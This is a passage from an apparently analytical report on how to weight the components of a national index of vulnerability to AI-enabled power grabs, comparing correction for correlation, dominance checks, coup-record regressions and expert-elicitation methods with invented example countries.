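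Like PCA weights, the corrected weights change with the data. If the correlation between AI and each political component rises from 0.1 to 0.4, the corrected weights become 0.20 for each political component and 0.40 for AI, so A scores 51 and B scores 49. A again ranks as the more vulnerable country, although neither country has changed. With as few countries as Snell and colleagues cover in their pilot, chance alone could shift the correlation that much. A builder can avoid this by fixing the weights in the first year, but then the components' influence drifts from the target in later years.

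Small samples can make the calculation impossible. In the five invented countries, the AI score happens to be an exact linear combination of the other three scores, so the correlation matrix of the four scores has no inverse and the formula cannot be applied. When components are nearly redundant, the formula can be applied, but small changes in the data produce large changes in the corrected weights.

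Strong correlations can also make weights negative. Suppose institutions correlate at 0.8 with both the army and elites, which correlate with each other at only 0.5, while AI still correlates at 0.1 with the other three. Institutions then move so closely with the army and elites that they would have too much influence even with a weight of zero. The formula gives institutions −0.20, the army and elites 0.39 each, and AI 0.41. These weights give all four components equal influence, but because the weight on institutions is negative, a government that dismantles its courts lowers its vulnerability score.

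Paruolo and colleagues looked for weights that would give each component its promised influence in the five of their indices that use a weighted sum, and four of the five needed at least one negative weight. The exception was the Sustainable Society Index, which had the widest gap between promised and actual influence. The weight of "sustainable world" would have to rise from 0.29 to 0.41, and that of "sustainable use of resources", which is meant to have equal influence, would have to fall to 0.16.

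Becker, Saisana and colleagues (2017), in *Weights and importance in composite indicators*, repeated this exercise with curves instead of straight lines. The Resource Governance Index covers 58 countries and gives reporting practices a weight of 0.4 and its three other components 0.2 each. For reporting practices to be twice as influential as each of the others, they would need a weight of 1.30, and safeguards and quality controls would need a weight of −0.46. When Becker and colleagues allowed only positive weights, nearly all the weight went to reporting practices and South Africa fell 31 places, but reporting practices still had less than twice the influence of safeguards.

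The Good Country Index has seven equally weighted components. One of them, international peace and security, correlates negatively with the other six and has less than 2 percent of the total influence, where an equal share would be 14 percent. The weights that equalize influence include a negative weight for peace and security, so a country would lose points for contributing more to it. The correlation ratio doesn't reveal this problem because, like any squared measure, it doesn't distinguish positive from negative influence. Anyone who optimizes weights this way has to check the signs separately.

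Becker and colleagues advise against applying such weights blindly and treat them as a diagnostic tool. The correction did work well in their third case, a water retention index whose five indicators are only weakly correlated. Weights between 0.10 and 0.29 were enough to equalize the indicators' influence. The Global Innovation Index uses a cruder version, in which every weight is 0.5 or 1. This doesn't balance influence exactly, but it is simple to explain and can't produce a negative weight.

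### Exchange rates or influence

If weights justified in advance are exchange rates, there is a good reason not to correct them for correlations between components, though Beauducel and Kock find it hard to think of one. An expert answering a swing-weighting question judges what happens inside a country, and the correlations between components in the rest of the world have no bearing on that judgement. The corrected weights of 0.44 and 0.19 imply that one AI point offsets 2.3 institutional points, a rate that no expert gave.

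Influence also depends on how much countries differ, which isn't the same as how much danger they face. If every army bought all its AI from one supplier, every country would score 100 on supplier concentration. That indicator would have no influence on the ranking, but it should still add points to every country's total. A formula that aims at equal influence raises a component's weight as countries' scores on it become more alike, so small differences count for more.

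Correlated components may each deserve their full weight. The OECD discusses an index of e-business in which the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website correlate at 0.88. It advises index builders to ask whether the two measure different things before cutting their weights. Scores for courts and armies measure different things, so a high correlation between them is not enough reason to cut their weights.

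The squared correlation is only one way to define "equal influence." Becker and colleagues split each component's influence into a part that comes through its correlations with other components and a part that is its own. With equal weights and the invented correlations, each political component has an influence of 0.71, of which 0.66 comes through the other components and 0.05 is its own. AI has an influence of 0.19, of which 0.11 is its own. AI's own variation therefore already moves the index more than twice as much as any political component's own variation, so a builder who cares about a component's own part has no reason to give AI more weight.

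Psychometricians in the 1960s used another definition of influence, which divides the variance of the index into shares that sum to 1. Component i's share is the covariance of wᵢxᵢ with the index, divided by the variance of the index. With equal stated weights, AI's share is 15 percent. Equal shares require a weight of 0.33 on AI and 0.22 on each of the others, which gives A a score of 55 and B a score of 44. Paruolo and colleagues prefer the correlation ratio because these shares can be negative. Both definitions are reasonable, but the choice between them determines which country ranks as more vulnerable, so a builder who promises equal influence has to say which one they mean.

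Paruolo and colleagues also suggest replacing the weighted sum with a kind of vote, in which they think weights would measure importance. The builder compares two countries on one component at a time, and each component's weight goes to whichever country is more vulnerable on it. With equal weights, A gets 0.75 and B gets 0.25, and B ranks as more vulnerable only if AI's weight exceeds 0.5. Spread no longer matters, but correlation still does, because three political components that usually favour the same country will usually outweigh AI. The method also ignores the size of each gap, so B's 75-point lead on AI counts no more than a one-point lead. da Silva Vieira and colleagues warn that a country with a critical failing on one indicator can still win most comparisons of this kind.

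For an index of vulnerability, the case for treating weights as exchange rates between components is stronger. The score is supposed to show how exposed a country is, and a country doesn't become more exposed because others have changed. Builders who obtained their weights by swing weighting should therefore not adjust them. Those who used budget allocation or AHP can be less sure of their weights, because experts asked about importance may have meant influence, exchange rates or neither. These builders can show the experts each component's effective influence under the weights and ask whether they intended it.

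Builders who have told governments or the public that the four components affect the ranking equally should either correct the weights to make this true or withdraw the claim. If the correction requires a negative weight, withdrawing the claim is the only sensible option. In either case, publishing each component's effective influence beside its stated weight would add only one column to a table, and would stop readers from assuming that a component with a quarter of the weight determines a quarter of the result.

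## How much do rankings change when the weights change?

Whether AI should get a weight of 0.25 or 0.44 is worth arguing about only if the answer changes the ranking. For some pairs of countries it can't. One country dominates another if it scores at least as high on every component and higher on at least one. Among the five invented countries, D dominates all the others, and all the others dominate E. The gap between D and A, for example, is

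S_D − S_A = 5w₁ + 5w₂ + 10w₃ + 80w₄

Because no weight is negative, no term in the sum is negative, so D ranks above A with any positive weights. D always ranks first and E always ranks last.

Dominance determines the order of seven of the ten pairs, so weights are needed only for the other three: A and B, A and C, and B and C.

### Where the order changes

Let w be the weight on AI, and share the rest equally among the three political components. Country A, the fragile state with little AI, averages 75 on those components. Country B, the well-ordered state with a lot of AI, averages 21.67. Their scores are then

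S_A = 75(1 − w) + 15w = 75 − 60w

S_B = 21.67(1 − w) + 90w = 21.67 + 68.33w

Countries A and B have equal scores when 53.33 = 128.33w, or w = 0.416. Country C scores 50 − 20w, so B passes C at w = 0.32 and C passes A at w = 0.625.

| Weight on AI | Order, most vulnerable first | Weights from earlier sections that give this order |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.32 | D, A, C, B, E | PCA (0.07), first AHP expert (0.10), equal (0.25), swing weighting (0.29) |
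| 0.32 to 0.42 | D, A, B, C, E | "40 percent for AI" |
| 0.42 to 0.63 | D, B, A, C, E | Corrected for equal influence (0.44), second AHP expert (0.47), alarmed budget (0.50) |
| Above 0.63 | D, B, C, A, E | – |

The two AHP experts fall in different rows even though they used the same method, and PCA and equal weighting share a row despite having little else in common. These countries' rankings depend less on which method the builders choose than on how dangerous the builders, or their experts, think AI is.

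Changing the weights can reverse the order of two countries even when their scores are far apart. With equal weights, A leads B by 21 points, but each 0.01 added to AI's weight narrows the gap by 1.28 points because the two countries have nearly opposite profiles. The same change narrows the gap between A and C by only 0.4 points.

Sharing the remaining weight unequally moves the crossing points, but not very far. B passes A at an AI weight of 0.35 if all the rest goes to elites, and at 0.46 if it all goes to institutions. B can't pass C unless AI's weight is at least 0.29. So if experts agree that AI deserves less than 0.29, their weights will produce the same full ranking even if they disagree about everything else. If they can't agree on that, builders can report rank acceptability, the share of plausible weight sets under which a country takes a given rank.

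Dominance also has a weakness, because it takes the component scores as given. D's institutional score is only five points above A's, and weighting the indicators inside that component differently could reverse their order. Anyone who disputes those weights has to look for dominance among the indicators themselves. With dozens of indicators, dominance will be rare, because in almost any pair of countries each does better than the other on at least one indicator.

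### Twenty-three countries, five methods

The OECD compared weighting methods on real data. It ranked 23 countries on the eight indicators of the Technology Achievement Index, where first place is best, using five sets of weights. Here are six of the countries:

| Country | Equal weights | Factor analysis | Benefit of the doubt | Budget allocation | AHP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
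| Korea | 5 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Netherlands | 6 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 11 |
| Singapore | 8 | 11 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Norway | 12 | 9 | 5 | 13 | 16 |
| Slovenia | 23 | 22 | 22 | 23 | 23 |

Finland ranks first under every set of weights, and the same five countries always fill the last five places, so most of the movement is in between. Korea reaches second place under AHP because the judges put 0.46 of the weight on technology exports and university enrolment, where it scores well. Norway's strengths include internet use, telephones and electricity, which together have 0.375 of the weight when all eight indicators count equally but only 0.18 under AHP, and Norway drops to 16th.

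The usual summary of such a comparison is Spearman's rank correlation, which equals 1 when two rankings are identical:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

Here d is the number of places a country moves and n is the number of countries. The ρ between the equal-weight and AHP rankings is 0.95. Even with a correlation this high, changing the weights moved the Netherlands down from 6th to 11th.

The same changes in rank lower ρ less as n grows. In a ranking of 150 countries, one country could fall 60 places while the 60 below it each moved up one, and ρ would still be 0.993. If five pairs of countries swapped ranks, each country moving 40 places, ρ would be 0.97. The coefficient also counts every country equally. The well-run states with a great deal of AI may be only 20 of the 150, but if they are home to most of the advanced AI, readers will look them up first.

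### Letting each country choose its weights

Norway does best under benefit-of-the-doubt weights, which give each country whatever weights make its own score highest. If yₖᵢ is country k's score on component i, with higher meaning better, then country r's score is the largest value of Σwᵢyᵣᵢ that non-negative weights can produce without any country scoring above 1 under the same weights. The method is politically attractive because, as the OECD points out, a government can't complain that its weights are unfair when any others would have given it a lower score.

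The drawbacks are considerable. Several countries often tie at the maximum score of 1, as Finland, Sweden and the United States do in the technology example, and then many sets of weights fit equally well. A country already at 1 can't improve its score, and each country's largest weights tend to go to whatever it does well. The weights in the technology example all lie between 0.13 and 0.22, but even that narrow range lifts Norway from 12th to 5th.

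On a vulnerability index the results would be worse. Subtracting each invented country's vulnerability scores from 100 gives its safety scores. E is the safest on every component, so the calculation reduces to dividing each of a country's safety scores by E's score on the same component and keeping the largest result. Country A gets 85/90, or 0.94, because all its weight goes to AI, where its vulnerability is low. Country B also gets 0.94, because all its weight goes to institutions. C gets 0.78. Country A thus ties for second safest despite its unreliable army and weak courts, and its score reflects neither problem.

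Someone trying to seize power would look for a country's weak points and ignore the rest, so an index builder could reverse the method and give each country the weights that make it look most vulnerable. The scores would then be 1 for D, 0.95 for B, 0.94 for A, 0.69 for C and 0.25 for E. This list is reasonable for screening, since it flags both A and B, but it can't usefully rank the two because each is judged on a different component.

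### Uneven profiles move most

Da Silva Vieira and colleagues compared 17 ways of combining indicators of wellbeing, using ten invented countries with scores for carbon emissions, material footprint, life expectancy, education and income. One of the methods was a plain average, and 13 of the other 16 had rank correlations with it of between 0.88 and 0.99. The lowest correlations were 0.55 for PCA and 0.56 for benefit of the doubt, the two methods that take their weights from the data.

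Two of the countries have deliberately extreme profiles, and their ranks changed most. One has the worst possible environmental scores and good social ones. Most methods rank it ninth or tenth, but PCA ranks it first, because environmental and social scores correlate negatively in this data set and PCA gives the environmental indicators negative weights. The other has perfect environmental scores and the worst possible social ones. It ranks last on the plain average but ties for first under benefit of the doubt.

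Weights chosen by people changed the ranking less. Raising the weight on carbon emissions to 0.30 and cutting education and income each to 0.15 gave a correlation of 0.92 with the plain average, and half of the ten made-up countries changed rank. Switching to a geometric mean gave 0.97, and half of them changed rank there too. Da Silva Vieira and colleagues warn against interpreting differences smaller than about 0.1, and ten made-up countries can't show how common extreme profiles are. But the example does show that a country's profile determines whether it changes rank, and a well-governed state with a lot of AI has an extreme profile on the vulnerability index.

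### Two recent AI indices

The most reassuring evidence comes from *The Sentience Readiness Index* (Rost, 2026), which scores 30 countries and the European Union on how prepared they are for the possibility that AI systems could be sentient. Two of its six categories have weights of 0.20 and the other four have 0.15. Equal weights produce almost the same ranking, with a correlation of 0.995, and only one jurisdiction moves between the index's five tiers, which range from "unprepared" to "well prepared".

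Such a high correlation was nearly inevitable because the original weights were already close to equal and the categories rise and fall together, with the first principal component explaining 71 percent of their variance. Rozeboom's formula would have predicted a correlation above 0.99.

Rost also tried a much larger change, giving research and adaptive capacity a weight of 0.30 each and the other categories 0.10 each. The rank correlation was still 0.957, but ten of the 31 jurisdictions changed tier. Applying these weights to the published category scores moves the Netherlands from 19th to about 8th, because it scores 65 on research and 70 on adaptive capacity but only 8 on how much its institutions engage with the subject.

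The scores may be a bigger problem than the weights. Rost produced them with language models, followed by rounds of expert review. The Netherlands' total varied by 20 points across repeated scorings, from 30 to 50, while the harsh reweighting raises it by about 15. Someone building an index with noisy AI scores could easily spend more effort on the AI component's weight than the ranking justifies.

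*Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026) uses much less equal weights. The index ranks 135 countries on how well they govern AI from a human rights perspective. It gives a weight of 0.6 to AI policy, 0.1 to the involvement of civil society organizations and 0.3 to enabling conditions, such as the rule of law. Equal weights would therefore more than triple the share of civil society and nearly halve that of policy.

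Adeleke and colleagues recalculated the ranking in 47 ways. They combined seven methods of scaling the data with three sets of weights and two kinds of average, then added five methods that use only ranks or pairwise comparisons. Among the versions with linear scaling and a plain average, changing the weights affected the ranking more than changing the scale did. About two thirds of the countries moved ten places or fewer, and the other 47 countries moved further.

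The published range of ranks for each country comes from 15 of these versions, after dropping the country's highest and lowest ranks. Norway is always first and South Sudan always last. China ranks 42nd, with a range from 40th to 72nd, and South Africa ranks 77th, with a range from 48th to 79th. These ranges are narrower than they would be with the geometric averages included, which changed the ranking more than anything else.

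Adeleke and colleagues' audit also uses what they call "absolute dominance", in which one country scores higher than another on all three pillars. They note that methodological choices cannot reverse the order of such a pair. Any index could easily publish a list of these pairs, which would be more informative than a correlation because readers could look up the two countries they care about.

They hope to raise civil society's weight in future editions as the data improve. Giving poorly measured components a low weight is common, but it confuses importance with data quality. A weight is an exchange rate between components, and poor survey coverage doesn't make civil society matter less. The builders of a vulnerability index will be tempted to do the same with AI, whose indicators are the newest. If they do, they will rank well-run states that rely heavily on AI as safe partly because nobody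 has measured that reliance well.

### The CORDA pilot

The existing work most similar to the vulnerability index is the pilot by Snell and colleagues on AI-amplified democratic backsliding. They followed the OECD's guidelines and chose 27 countries for their geographical and political variety. They rescaled each indicator using its lowest and highest values, then averaged the five drivers with equal weights.

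Denmark has the safest score, 86.2, and China the least safe, 28.6. The top ten are all liberal democracies. Authoritarian states score low on every driver, while hybrid regimes do fairly well on the information environment, elites and polarization but badly on economic inequality and state capacity.

Snell and colleagues varied the weights, the scaling and the treatment of missing data, and found the ranking "almost always robust". The exception was geometric averaging, which moved New Zealand down nine places.

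Like New Zealand, every country in the top two thirds of the ranking scores lowest on polarization. Polarization also varies less than the other drivers, with a spread of 32 points against about 60 for the others. In a plain average this limits how much it can move the ranking, so even doubling its weight might do little. Geometric averaging works on proportions, so a low score pulls a country's result down further. Suppose one country scores 90 on four drivers and 40 on polarization, while another scores 78 on all five. The first has the higher plain average, 80 against 78, but its geometric mean is only 76.5, which puts it below the second.

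AI's weight may still matter despite the pilot's stable rankings, because none of the pilot's five drivers is AI. The 29 AI indicators are spread across the drivers alongside 88 general ones, so shifting weight between drivers is a much weaker test than raising a separate AI component from 0.25 to 0.5. The general indicators probably also explain much of the stability, because countries with strong democracies tend to do well on most of them. Snell and colleagues plan to add indicators of AI in the executive branch, where a country like B would look dangerous. If these correlate weakly with the rest, the ranking could become sensitive to the weights.

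### When AI multiplies other weaknesses

Snell and colleagues included the general indicators partly so that authoritarian states would score worse than democracies with the same AI capability. They had discussed the idea with Jeba Sania, whose case studies for the Future of Life Institute suggest that even low-level AI is risky where power is already concentrated. A plain average does give authoritarian states lower scores, but each step up in AI capability lowers an authoritarian state's score by the same amount as a democracy's. Sania's finding implies that it should lower the authoritarian state's score more, at least at first.

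No choice of weights can fix this. Suppose AI multiplies political weakness, and three invented countries have scores of 90 and 10, 10 and 90, and 50 and 50 on political weakness and AI. The products are 900, 900 and 2,500, so the balanced country is in the most danger. In a weighted sum with a weight of w on AI, the three countries score

90 − 80w, 10 + 80w and 50

The balanced country can never rank above both of the others, because it ranks above the first only if w is more than 0.5 and above the second only if w is less than 0.5.

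Likewise, no set of non-negative weights in a weighted arithmetic mean puts Country C, which is moderately weak on everything, above both A and B. A geometric mean can do so. With a weight of 0.6 on the average political score and 0.4 on AI, C scores 40.8, A 39.4 and B 38.3. A plotter in C would have some AI to exploit and would face courts and an army already in poor shape, while a plotter in A or B would either have less AI to exploit or face stronger institutions.

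A builder who multiplies the components must also choose whether to multiply vulnerability or safety scores. When Snell and colleagues tested geometric averaging, they multiplied safety scores, so one bad driver lowered a country's score. Multiplying the vulnerability scores has the opposite effect, because one good component makes a country look safer. With equal weights on the four components, country B's vulnerability score falls from 38.75 to 30. If the builder instead multiplies the safety scores and subtracts the result from 100, B scores 53 and passes C, which scores 46.

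Whether the builder should multiply vulnerabilities or safety scores depends on how a seizure would happen. Multiplying vulnerabilities is right if plotters need every safeguard to fail, since a loyal army then protects a country however much AI it uses. If one failure is enough, the builder should multiply safety scores instead. Davidson and colleagues give reasons for both. They think secret loyalties are most dangerous once the army depends on AI, which requires two failures together. But they also think AI could replace the soldiers and officials whose refusal now stops a coup, in which case the human army's loyalty would no longer protect the country.

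A builder who can't decide could keep the weighted sum and add a term for the combination, such as k × x₄ × (x₁ + x₂ + x₃)/300, where k sets how strongly AI and political weakness reinforce each other. Experts could supply k by answering the swing-weighting questions a second time, for a country that is already vulnerable on every other component. But k would be another number that nobody can check against a record of seizures.

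## Can anything stand in for the missing outcome data?

Two index builders who disagree about AI's weight can rank countries A and B in opposite orders, and there is no record of AI-enabled seizures to check their rankings against. Other evidence might still favor one set of weights. Builders can use the long record of ordinary coups, ask experts to rate whole countries instead of separate components, and test experts on questions with known answers to see which of them deserve the most trust.

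### The record of ordinary coups

Powell and Thyne, two political scientists, keep a widely used list of coups. They count any illegal and open attempt by soldiers or other members of the state elite to remove the sitting executive, and call it a success if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. *Political Fragility*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper by Cebotari, Chueca-Montuenga and colleagues (2024), reports that the list had 491 attempts in 97 countries between 1950 and September 2023, about half of them successful. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* compares that total with more than 12,000 country-years (one country observed for one year), which gives a base rate of about 4 percent.

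Other definitions and periods give different rates. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* lists 1,161 events from 1945 to early 2026, but 281 of them are conspiracies. *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (Baker, Eltokhy and Guo, 2026) uses an earlier version of that list and finds coup activity in about 8 percent of country-years. Predictive Heuristics' *How are coups measured?* reports coup attempts in only 1.2 percent of country-years in the 2010s.

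A builder could use this record to estimate how much the three political components should count relative to one another. The usual tool is logistic regression, which models the odds of a coup:

log[p/(1 − p)] = c + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₃

Here p is the probability of an attempt in the following year, and x₁ to x₃ are a country's institutional, civil-military and elite scores. The ratio b₂/b₁ is the number of points on the institutional score that have the same effect on p as one point on the civil-military score. A ratio of weights in the index works the same way. If the regression gave coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.01, the civil-military component would get three fifths of the total weight given to the political components.

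### What predicts a coup

Published models give different values for those coefficients. Cebotari and colleagues trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, on 55 variables for 192 countries from 1970 to 2019. They tested it on data from 2020 to 2022. Of the ten countries with recent coups, all but Myanmar were among the 25 that the model ranked most at risk. The best predictors were a young population and a recent coup, followed by low income, economic and political instability, conflict and weak democracy.

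LSE's *Can We Predict Which Countries Are Most at Risk of a Coup?*, by four master's students, covers 150 countries from 1980 to 2024. By contrast, it finds that the armed forces' influence in government had an importance score more than six times that of the next predictor, while growth, inflation and poverty mattered little on their own. Importance scores generally measure how much a model relies on a variable across all countries, which is closer to effective influence than to an exchange rate, so the result is weaker support for a very large civil-military weight than it seems.

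The disagreement arises partly because results depend heavily on which other variables a model includes. Gassebner, Gutmann and Voigt (2016), in *When to Expect a Coup D'État?*, ran more than three million regressions to test 66 proposed causes of coups in many different combinations. Most failed the test. Slow growth, earlier coups and other political violence held up best, and none is a component of the vulnerability index.

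Some coefficients also have the wrong sign. The LSE students found that stronger judicial constraints on the executive went with a higher risk of a coup, perhaps because rulers in some countries use the courts against their rivals. Baker and colleagues found that coup-proofing, which includes dividing the army into units that can check one another, went with weaker regimes. They suspect that governments adopt it when they already feel threatened. A builder who copied these signs into the index would treat judicial constraints and divided commands as dangers, although the index includes them as safeguards.

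A variable can predict coups without making them easier. In *Where are coups most likely to occur in 2017?*, Ward and Beger (2017) put the risk of an attempt in the United States at about 2 percent. They thought this might look high and attributed it to infant mortality, which is higher there than in other rich countries. Infant mortality helps forecast coups because it tends to be high where states are weak, but that doesn't justify giving it a weight in an index of how easily someone could seize power.

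The builder also has to decide whether the index is about attempts or successes. Baker and colleagues model the two separately and estimate that democracy mainly reduces attempts. They calculate that there would have been about 7 percent fewer coups if every country had been one standard deviation more democratic. Gassebner and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Bell that concluded the opposite, that democracy affects whether coups succeed but not whether they occur. Success is closer to what the vulnerability index measures, but only countries that have had coup attempts provide evidence about it.

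Even a regression whose coefficients had sensible signs would mostly describe autocracies, where about 92 percent of the coups that Cebotari and colleagues classify by regime took place. They also find that economic and political shocks raise the risk of a coup much more in countries with weak institutions, and hardly affect it in countries with strong ones. The relative weights that fit a poor autocracy may therefore be far off for an established democracy, which is where Davidson and colleagues think AI adds a new danger.

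### Can past coups choose between two sets of weights?

A builder could test existing weights instead of estimating new ones, by calculating the political part of the index for past years under each set of weights and checking which set ranks the cases with coups higher. The standard measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen case with a coup scores higher than a randomly chosen case without one. Guessing gets 0.5 on average and a perfect ranking gets 1.

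The IMF model's AUC for 2020 to 2022 was 0.878. The Predictive Heuristics forecasts for 2010 to 2019 had an AUC of 0.81, with a standard error of about 0.06 because only 18 cases had a coup attempt. Testing two sets of weights on the same countries makes the comparison more precise, but the two sets will also rank those countries similarly. If the three political components correlate with one another at 0.7, an index that weights them 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 correlates at 0.94 with one that weights them 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. A decade of recent coups is therefore unlikely to show which set predicts coups better.

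The full record since 1950 has enough coups to detect a modest difference, but older coups would dominate the result because there were about 12 a year in the 1960s and 3 a year in the 2010s. Cebotari and colleagues find that economic instability and weak policies were among the main drivers of coups up to the 1990s, and that political instability has since become relatively more important. The builder could use only recent coups, but that would leave far fewer cases.

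### Where the coup record stops

None of this helps set the weight for AI. Armstrong (2001) points out in *Judgmental Bootstrapping* that a regression will find no effect for a variable that never varied, and every country's AI score would have been zero for most of the years since 1950.

Coups are also only one way to seize power. Wiblin (2025), in *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group*, lists two others, in which a private group could build its own AI-controlled forces or an elected leader could use AI to dismantle checks and balances. Powell and Thyne's definition excludes both because it covers only attempts by state elites to remove the executive. Weights based on their list would probably be too low for institutions, because courts and legislatures matter most when the threat comes from the executive. A builder could partly correct this with a second regression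 on past cases of leaders who removed the checks on their own power.

AI may also change how much the political components matter, because it could end the dependence on other people that Davidson and colleagues describe. Baker and colleagues build this dependence into their model, in which a coup succeeds if the share of potential participants who join is at least as large as the regime's strength, and each person decides whether to join partly by guessing what the others will do. Of the 82 coups in their data with broad support, 71 succeeded. None of the 198 conspiracies did, probably because a successful conspiracy would have been counted as a coup.

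If AI systems could do the soldiers' work, a plotter could reach the required strength without persuading anyone to join. The troops' loyalty would then matter less, and control of the military's AI would matter more. Exchange rates from past coups are therefore more believable for a country like A, where soldiers still do nearly everything, than for a country like B, which has already handed much of the work to AI.

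### Inferring weights from ratings of whole countries

Experts can imagine a seizure of power that hasn't happened. In judgmental bootstrapping, they rate whole cases, and an analyst finds the weights that best reproduce their ratings. Dawes's models of judges were built this way. Armstrong recommends the method when there is no outcome data, and suggests using five to ten experts, few variables, and at least 20 invented cases or more than 100 real ones.

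Invented countries are better than real ones for this index. Weak courts and unreliable armies tend to occur together in real countries, so the index's builder can't tell which of the two an expert's ratings reflect. The builder can vary each component separately in invented profiles, as long as the experts still find the countries believable.

Suppose each component is either 20 or 80. That makes 16 possible profiles, and an expert rates the vulnerability of each from 0 to 100, then does so again a week later. The analyst fits

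y = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₃ + b₄x₄ + e

where y is the rating and e is whatever the four scores don't explain. Because the profiles are balanced, each coefficient is easy to calculate by hand. If profiles with an AI score of 80 get ratings that are 24 points higher on average than those with a score of 20, then b₄ is 24/60, or 0.4. Differences of 12 points for institutions, 18 for civil-military relations and 6 for elites give coefficients of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1. These happen to sum to 1, so they can serve directly as weights, and country A scores 51.5 and country B 48.

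The same expert, asked to divide 100 points, might have given only 20 to AI, 20 to elites, and 30 each to institutions and civil-military relations. A would then score 63.5 and B 34.5. The builder can show the expert both sets of weights and ask which is closer to what they believe. The two sets may differ because a few profiles alarmed the expert, or because the expert never thought about what the points meant.

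The inferred weights are also imprecise. If the expert's ratings typically differ from the fitted equation's predictions by about 10 points, each coefficient has a standard error of about 0.06. AI's weight could then plausibly be from 0.28 to 0.52, and the ranking of A and B reverses within that range. If the expert rates the same profiles twice, the builder can see how much of the scatter comes from the expert's inconsistency.

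Companies use conjoint analysis, which relies on nearly the same mathematics, to learn how much customers care about price or battery life. Customers are the authority on their own preferences, and the company can later see what people buy. A coup specialist, by contrast, is giving an opinion about a fact and can be wrong.

### The expert's policy and the truth

Armstrong's review found that bootstrapped models predicted outcomes more accurately than the experts they were based on in 8 of 11 comparisons, tied in two and did worse in one. Some of these comparisons come from the studies Dawes used. In a later study, 13 managers forecast how many advertising pages *Time* magazine would sell in a year, and replacing the managers with their models reduced the error by 6.4 percent on average. Armstrong attributes the models' greater accuracy to their consistency, the explanation that Dawes came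 to reject.

The method recovers the expert's policy, the rule that best describes their ratings, and consistency doesn't help if that rule is wrong. In a 1917 study, experts rated 500 ears of corn to predict the size of the crop. They largely agreed with one another, and a model of a typical expert matched their ratings closely, but the model's predictions correlated only weakly with the actual yield. The experts had given too much weight to the length of the ear.

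Fifteen psychiatrists made a similar mistake when they predicted which of 40 patients would become violent. Their predictions correlated at 0.49 with how suspicious a patient seemed, but suspiciousness had almost no correlation with actual assaults. In both studies the researchers could find the error because they knew what had happened. A panel that gave too much weight to military AI could be just as unanimous, and researchers would have no outcome data to check its weights against.

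Armstrong reports one case in which models of people's judgments predicted worse than the people themselves. Interviewers in the Israeli army predicted the success of 26,197 conscripts. The interviewers rated independent-minded conscripts more highly, but the researchers measured success by disciplinary offences, which independence would not be expected to prevent. The models applied the interviewers' rule more consistently than the interviewers did, and predicted slightly worse. Experts on AI-enabled coups could have a similar problem if some are thinking about attempts and others about permanent takeovers, so the rating question has to define the event exactly.

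Armstrong also cites a 1975 study by Cook and Stewart that compared seven ways of getting weights from experts, including dividing 100 points and making paired comparisons. All seven reproduced the experts' decisions about equally well. The choice of method can still matter because, as Wilks showed, quite different weights can produce similar totals. The methods are most likely to disagree on countries like A and B, which have nearly opposite profiles, so the builder should include such profiles among the cases that experts rate.

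### Scoring experts on questions with known answers

Without outcome data to check the experts' weights against, it may still be possible to test the experts themselves. The mathematician Roger Cooke described a method for this, which he called the classical model, in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991). Each expert answers calibration questions, often about ten. The organizers know the answers or soon will, but the experts don't. For each question, the expert gives a low, a middle and a high value, which they think the true answer has a 5, 50 and 95 percent chance of falling below, respectively.

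A well-calibrated expert should find that about 5 percent of the true answers lie below the low value, 45 percent between low and middle, 45 percent between middle and high, and 5 percent above. Let p₁ to p₄ be these expected shares and s₁ to s₄ the shares that actually occur over N questions. The calibration score is

P(χ²₃ ≥ 2N × Σsᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ))

where χ²₃ is a chi-square variable with three degrees of freedom. This is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. A second score, called information, rewards narrow ranges, because anyone can be right by giving ranges so wide that they are useless. The expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, and experts whose calibration is below a chosen minimum get no weight.

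Here are three invented experts who each answered ten questions, with a minimum calibration score of 0.05:

| Invented expert | True answers outside the expert's 90 percent range | Calibration | Information | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0 of 10 | 0.55 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Confident | 4 of 10 | 0.10 | 2 | 0.27 |
| Very confident | 6 of 10 | 0.002 | 3 | 0 |

The very confident expert gets no weight, even though their ranges are three times as informative as the cautious expert's. These weights apply to experts rather than components, and a builder would use them to average the experts' answers about institutions, armies, elites and AI.

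### Does the scoring work?

Clemen (2008) tested the classical model by removing one calibration question at a time, scoring the experts on the rest and then predicting the missing answer. Performance weights beat equal weights for the experts in only 9 of 14 studies, which could easily have happened by chance. Cooke replied that the test is unfair because removing a question that an expert got badly wrong raises that expert's weight in the prediction for that same question.

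*Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) used a different test on 33 studies, scoring the experts on 80 percent of the questions and testing the resulting weights on the other 20 percent. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 26 of the studies on a measure that multiplies calibration by information. They did better because their ranges were much narrower, although their calibration on the new questions was worse. For a risk that nobody has observed, an index builder might reasonably prefer the wider ranges that equal weights produce.

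Finding suitable questions for this index would be difficult. Some could come from the history of coups, but the answers depend on the dataset. About half of all attempts succeeded on Powell and Thyne's list. On the Cline Center's list, the share is 54 percent if conspiracies are excluded and 41 percent if they are included. An expert could score poorly just for having a different definition in mind. Other questions could cover AI developments that the organizers will be able to check within months, such as how many governments will sign a certain kind of contract or how well new systems will do on a certain test.

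An expert who scores well on one subject may not do well on another. A historian may know how often palace guards change sides but not how a military AI system fails, so the builder should at least score experts separately on coups and on AI. Even then, both sets of questions test knowledge of the world as it is, while AI's weight depends on how coups and AI would interact. The cautious expert's habit of giving wide ranges is valuable here and probably carries over to some extent.

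Cooke's method is also hard to apply to weights, because it is designed for quantities that someone could in principle measure, such as the number of coups in a year, and "the weight of AI" is not one of them. The builder can get closer by asking experts how many of 100 countries with a given profile would suffer a seizure of power within ten years, and inferring the weights from the answers for different profiles. Those numbers could in principle be measured, but the true values are as unavailable as any other outcome data.

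### Using the evidence together

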